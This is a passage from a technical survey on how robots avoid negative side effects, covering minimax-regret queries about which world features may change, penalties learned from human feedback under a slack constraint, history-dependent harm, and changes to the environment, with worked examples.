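*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) sorts the features of the world, such as the state of a carpet or the position of a box, into three groups: free features, which the robot may change; locked features, which it must never change; and unknown features, which could be free or locked. The robot treats unknown features as locked until the user permits a change. The best policy under this rule is safe but may be very slow, and asking the user a well-chosen question can make a faster one available.

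The following example adapts theirs, with illustrative costs. A robot has to reach a switch and knows four routes.

| Route | Cost | Unknown features it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Long way round | 20 | none |
| Over the carpet | 8 | carpet |
| Through the door, moving a box | 11 | door, box |
| Through the door, around the box | 15 | door |

The planner first works out which features could affect its plan. If the user permitted everything, the robot would cross the carpet. If the user forbade only the carpet, it would open the door and move the box. If the user also forbade moving the box, it would walk around it. A second box stands in a far corner, but no best route involves moving it, so the planner doesn't need to ask about it.

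Suppose the robot may ask about only one feature. Zhang and colleagues choose the question by its maximum regret, which is the most the robot could lose by asking it instead of another question. If Q is the set of features the robot asks about and C is the set the user would permit, then

$$\mathrm{MR}(Q)=\max_{Q',\,C}\left[u(Q',C)-u(Q,C)\right]$$

Here u(Q, C) is the value of the best policy once the robot has its answers, and Q′ is any other question covering the same number of features. Values in the table are savings compared with the long way round.

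| Question | Worst case | Saving | Saving with the best other question | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | carpet forbidden, door permitted | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Door | carpet permitted, door forbidden | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Box | carpet permitted | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The robot should ask about the carpet. Asking only about the box can never help, because permission to move it is useless without permission to open the door. If the robot may ask about two features, the carpet and the door are the best pair, with a maximum regret of 4. That worst case occurs if the user forbids the carpet but would have permitted both the door and the box.

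Checking every possible question takes too long when many features matter. Zhang and colleagues therefore start with one question and find the policy that gives it the highest regret. They add the features this policy changes to a pool, then consider other questions about features in the pool, and stop when they find no new features to add. They prove that this method finds a question with the lowest possible maximum regret.

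They tested the method on 1,500 random 6 × 6 grids, each with ten carpets that the user might want to keep clean. It always matched an exhaustive search and took less time. Its advantage over a faster greedy method was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions did well.

The user can also attach conditions to an answer, such as letting the robot open a door as long as it closes the door afterwards. In one test, the greedy method asked both its questions about the door. The minimax-regret method asked about the door and the carpet, because permission to leave the door open would save the robot only one step.

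Whatever the question, the answer only permits or forbids a change. A forbidden change works like an avoid condition. The robot must not make that change, however long the detour, even if no route is left.

### Learning a penalty from feedback

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, consider users who would tolerate some dirt on a rug if keeping it clean made a job take ten times as long. Their robot starts with no knowledge of which effects are harmful. It proceeds in three steps:

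1. Collect feedback on actions in different states.
2. Train a model on this feedback to predict a penalty for every action, including those on which it has no feedback.
3. Find the policy with the lowest expected penalty among those that do the main task nearly as well as possible.

The third step depends on the slack, δ, which is the largest loss on the main task that the user accepts. If V(π) is the expected value of policy π on that task, V* is the highest achievable value and N(π) is the expected penalty, the planner has to

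$$\text{minimise } N(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^*-V(\pi)\le\delta$$

With δ = 0, the task has strict priority and the penalty only breaks ties. A larger δ lets the planner consider policies that are slightly worse at the task but do less damage.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also calculate the smallest slack that avoids all side effects. The planner solves the problem once with every action available and once without the harmful ones, and the difference in value between the two solutions is the slack it needs. If no policy can complete the task without the harmful actions, no finite slack is enough.

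The forms of feedback differ in how much work they require and in what the planner concludes from them.

| Feedback | What the person does | What the planner concludes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | gives a number for a randomly chosen action | the penalty is that number | people can rarely give exact numbers |
| Approval | accepts or rejects a randomly chosen action | rejected actions all carry the same high penalty | mild and severe harm look alike |
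| Corrections | watches the robot and replaces bad actions | every other action in that state is harmful | someone has to watch constantly |
| Demonstrations | performs the whole task a few times | the robot's own action is harmful wherever it differs | states outside the demonstrations remain unknown |
| Exploration | writes penalties into a simulator beforehand | each action has the penalty the simulator gives | the person may write the wrong penalties |

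Corrections and demonstrations can both make harmless actions look harmful. Suppose a robot can move in four directions, and a person stops it from driving north onto a rug and sends it east instead. The planner then marks south and west as harmful too, although the person has expressed no view on them. If a demonstrator happens to walk to the left of a pillar and the robot's plan goes to the right, the planner marks going right as harmful.

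### What the experiments found

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested these forms of feedback on simulated 15 × 15 grids, with five versions of each of two problems. In one problem, a robot pushes a box to a goal and may dirty a rug on the way. In the other, a car may splash water when it drives fast through puddles, which is worse if pedestrians are nearby. Driving slowly avoids the splash but has a cost of 2 per move instead of 1. In both problems, the penalty was 5 for mild damage and 10 for severe damage.

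They compared the results with those of a robot that knew all the penalties and one that never learned about them. They also compared them with a third method, which used a weighted sum of task reward and relative reachability, the measure of lost options described earlier, adapted to work with learned penalties. They averaged all results over 100 trials.

When the robot could avoid all damage, corrections needed the fewest samples. Exact penalties and strict approval, in which the person rejects every harmful action, greatly reduced the damage after 500 queries. Lenient approval did worse because the person rejected only severe damage, so the planner never learned about mild damage. Even many demonstrations didn't always prevent damage, but they were better than no feedback. The weighted sum did badly with learned penalties no matter how many queries the robot made, though with perfect knowledge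 of the penalties it sometimes came close to the best possible result.

Exploration also worked well, with similar results whether the robot tried random actions in 10%, 50% or 90% of steps. The robot mostly stayed near its usual route, which limited what it learned about the rest of the grid but covered the states that mattered most for the task.

Strict approval was less useful when every route crossed some damaging surface, because it gave mild and severe damage the same penalty. The penalty therefore didn't lead the planner to favor a mildly damaging route. For these problems, the researchers set the slack at 15% of the expected task cost, because that had usually been enough to avoid damage in the other problems.

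Even with feedback, a planner is limited by what its model can represent. When the researchers removed surface type from the robot's model, the planner could no longer distinguish pushing the box over a rug from pushing it over bare floor, so it couldn't interpret feedback that rejected one and approved the other.

### Slack in the four-route example

In the four-route example, Direct has the highest net value, at 96. With a slack of 10%, the planner considers only routes with a net value of at least 0.9 × 96 = 86.4 and chooses the one with the lowest damage probability.

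| Slack | Lowest permitted net value | Permitted routes | Choice | Damage probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91.2 | Direct | Direct | 0.30 |
| 10% | 86.4 | Direct, Corridor | Corridor | 0.05 |
| 17% | 79.7 | Direct, Corridor, Yard | Yard | 0.02 |
| 20% | 76.8 | all four | Outside | 0 |

No penalty could make the planner choose Yard. Slack can, but only if it is between 16.7% and 18.75%. At 18.75% or more, Outside is available, and the planner chooses it because it causes no damage.

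The smallest slack that avoids all damage is therefore 18 points, but the user may not want to give up that much, since 12 of those points remove only the last 5 percentage points of risk. A planner with 20% slack gives up those 12 points anyway, and would do so even if Corridor broke glass only once in a million runs. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest letting users compare the results of several slack values.

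Setting the slack as a percentage can also be misleading. If arrival were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the net values would be 978 for Direct, 945 for Corridor, 890 for Yard and 888 for Outside. A slack of 10% would then permit all four routes, and the planner would choose Outside. Making delivery more valuable would lead the planner to choose a route that delivers less often. A slack of 10 points avoids this, because the planner then chooses Corridor when arrival is worth 100 and Direct when it is worth 1,000.

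### Asking for a slack, a price or a cap

Someone who depends on the robot's deliveries can often say how much delay is tolerable, but may not know what a broken glass is worth. Slack suits this user because it doesn't require expressing damage in the same units as time or money. Only the relative severity of different kinds of damage matters, so multiplying every learned penalty by ten would leave the choice of policy unchanged. With a price, the overall size of the penalty matters as well.

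An owner of fragile glass is more likely to know how often a breakage is acceptable, which is what a risk cap requires. Slack limits the loss on the task but not the damage. In the second building described earlier, where Corridor's net value is only 80, a slack of 10% permits only Direct, so the probability of damage rises to 30%. A cap of 0.10 would prevent this, but a cap doesn't limit the loss on the task and may be impossible to meet. At least one policy always satisfies a slack, because the best policy for the task loses nothing.

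If the robot may choose its route at random, the two limits can lead to the same policy. A slack of 5% requires an average net value of at least 91.2. The least damaging mixture that meets this requirement takes Direct with probability 0.2 and Corridor with probability 0.8. The same mixture is also the best one under a cap of 0.10.

All three methods require a number, and people may find it harder to give numbers than descriptions. In *PrioriTouch* (2025), 11 participants told a robot how to adjust its arm's contact with their bodies. Ten preferred describing what they wanted over setting magnitudes, and describing took significantly less mental effort. The researchers accepted some loss of precision for this. A planner could similarly let users choose between "six points worse and far fewer breakages" and "eighteen points worse and no breakages", then derive the slack from their answer.

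### Dividing the slack among states

The slack, δ, limits how much value a plan may give up over a whole run to avoid bad effects, but the planner used by Saisubramanian and colleagues enforces it separately in each state. It permits only actions that lose at most (1 − γ)δ compared with the best action in that state, where γ is the discount factor. This keeps the total loss within δ, but it can rule out a single precaution with a large loss even when the plan's total loss would stay within δ.

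*Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a robot that can wrap its box before pushing it over a rug. Wrapping would use 5 units of slack, which the total of 5 allows, but with γ = 0.99 each state's share is only 0.05. The planner therefore rules out wrapping, and the robot dirties the rug even when it has the exact penalty.

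This flaw is serious and hard to reconcile with the good results from 2022 on very similar problems. The discount factor may explain part of the difference. The earlier experiments used 0.95, which makes each state's share of the same total slack five times as large.

### Harm that depends on what happened before

Srivastava and colleagues' new planner applies the slack to the whole run and also handles side effects that depend on a sequence of actions. In their driving problem, a user tolerates a few fast drives through puddles but objects if they make up more than a quarter of the route. On a route of 20 steps, five are acceptable and six are not. No fixed penalty per puddle can represent this preference, because any penalty that totals zero for five puddles also totals zero for six.

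One solution is to add a count of puddles to the state, but this can make the planning problem much larger. Srivastava and colleagues instead learn a finite state controller, a small network of nodes that summarises what has happened so far. After each step, the controller moves to another node depending on a few observations, such as whether the car was driving fast and whether there was a puddle. At the end of the run, it predicts whether the harm was absent, mild or severe. The controller learns from complete runs that people have labelled with one of these three levels.

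The planner then treats each pair of state and node as one larger state and solves a linear programme based on expected visits, like those for constrained problems described earlier. The user sets a slack for the main task and a limit, similar to a risk cap, on the expected frequency of each kind of harm. There may be no policy that satisfies both.

In the box problem, a controller with eight nodes classified 91% of test runs correctly after training on 75 runs. In the driving problem, one with seven nodes classified 89% correctly after training on 300 runs. The next table gives the share of 10,000 simulated runs in which harm occurred, with a slack of 20% and a harm limit of zero. For harm that depends on history, the table counts only severe cases.

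| Problem | Harm depends on | No attempt to avoid harm | Earlier method with perfect penalties | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | current action | 97% | 97% | 0% |
| Driving | current action | 100% | 100% | 0.05% |
| Box | history | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Driving | history | 100% | 99% | 0% |

The new method also avoided mild harm in the last two cases. In the box problem, however, it found no policy with a slack of 15%. A designer must still choose which observations the controller receives. If these don't include puddles, the controller can't learn to count them.

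### Getting better answers from people

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets a robot choose both which states to ask about and what form of feedback to request. The robot groups similar states and asks more questions about groups where its predictions were wrong. It chooses the form of feedback based on how much it expects to learn, how likely the person is to answer, and how much effort answering would take.

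In four simulated problems, this prevented damage as well as or better than the alternatives. For one of them, an Atari game, the researchers used recordings of people's play and eye movements. But their planner adds the task cost and the learned penalty with fixed weights instead of using a slack. In a navigation problem where some damage was unavoidable, the average task cost rose from 36.1 without learning to 49.2 with it, a 36% increase that a slack of 15% would not have permitted. Anand and Saisubramanian also assumed that people always answer accurately and at once, and left tests with users for later work.

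People teaching a robot often neglect some aspects of the task. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot detects which aspects the teacher neglected, discards what it inferred about them, and asks the teacher to choose between two movements that differ in those aspects. In simulations, this recovered the teacher's preferences 13% better than a standard method after five questions, averaged over 20 settings.

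They also tested the method with 12 people, who judged simulated movements of a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. Both the targeted questions and an explanation of what to focus on significantly improved what the robot learned. But one participant wasn't sure how much to prioritize the highlighted aspect over the others. In the simulations with a single neglected aspect, focusing the answers on it helped at first but later made the results worse, because the answers didn't show how to balance it against the rest. Learning that an effect is bad therefore doesn't determine how much to give up to avoid it.

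Asking people for feedback more often doesn't necessarily make estimates of harm more accurate. In an experiment reported in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), people gave feedback 9.2 times on average when the system asked for it and 5.2 times when they had to volunteer it. The requested feedback was more positive, but the volunteered feedback reflected how safe people felt far better. A planner that relies mainly on requested feedback and treats every answer as equally informative could therefore underestimate the harm.

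### Harm that nobody noticed in time

People can give feedback only on harm they see or foresee. In their earlier review, Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. People discovered the problem only after companies had started selling such robots in Asia. A planner that learned from corrections could not have learned to avoid this harm before the first accident unless someone had foreseen it.

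Rare harm is particularly easy to miss. The 2022 method assumes that a harmful action causes damage every time, so one observation is enough to reveal it. In the four-route example, a person who watches 20 deliveries by Yard has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing no breakage and may well approve the route. Exploring in a simulator doesn't help with unforeseen harm, because someone has to write the harm into the simulator first.

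Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict their method to side effects that are undesirable but not critical for safety. If the first accident could kill someone, it is unacceptable to wait for feedback or to put the task ahead of avoiding harm. In such cases, the rule that a robot may change only what the user has permitted is safer, provided the model includes the feature at risk.

### Changing the building instead of the plan

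If a rug covers the whole floor, the robot can't keep it clean however much slack it has. Saisubramanian and colleagues propose that a person change the surroundings instead. The robot shows the person some of its planned runs, and the person chooses the change that prevents the most damage for its cost, such as covering the rug with a protective sheet. The robot then plans again, and the person reverses the change if the robot can no longer do its task well enough.

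In a simulated box problem with 24 possible changes, five sample runs were enough to find one that prevented all damage. This worked with no slack because the change didn't affect the robot's route. In a driving problem with potholes, comparing all the changes also eliminated the damage after ten sample runs, with a slack of 25%. Comparing only four reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it.

In the delivery robot example, someone could move the glassware out of the laboratory so that Direct no longer breaks anything. Suppose the move loses 500 points once, on the same scale as the routes. A user who would otherwise choose Corridor gains 6 points per delivery, so the gains exceed this loss after 84 deliveries, even without counting the breakages prevented. Whoever moves the glassware still has to find a place where other robots won't run into it, and the method doesn't check for this.
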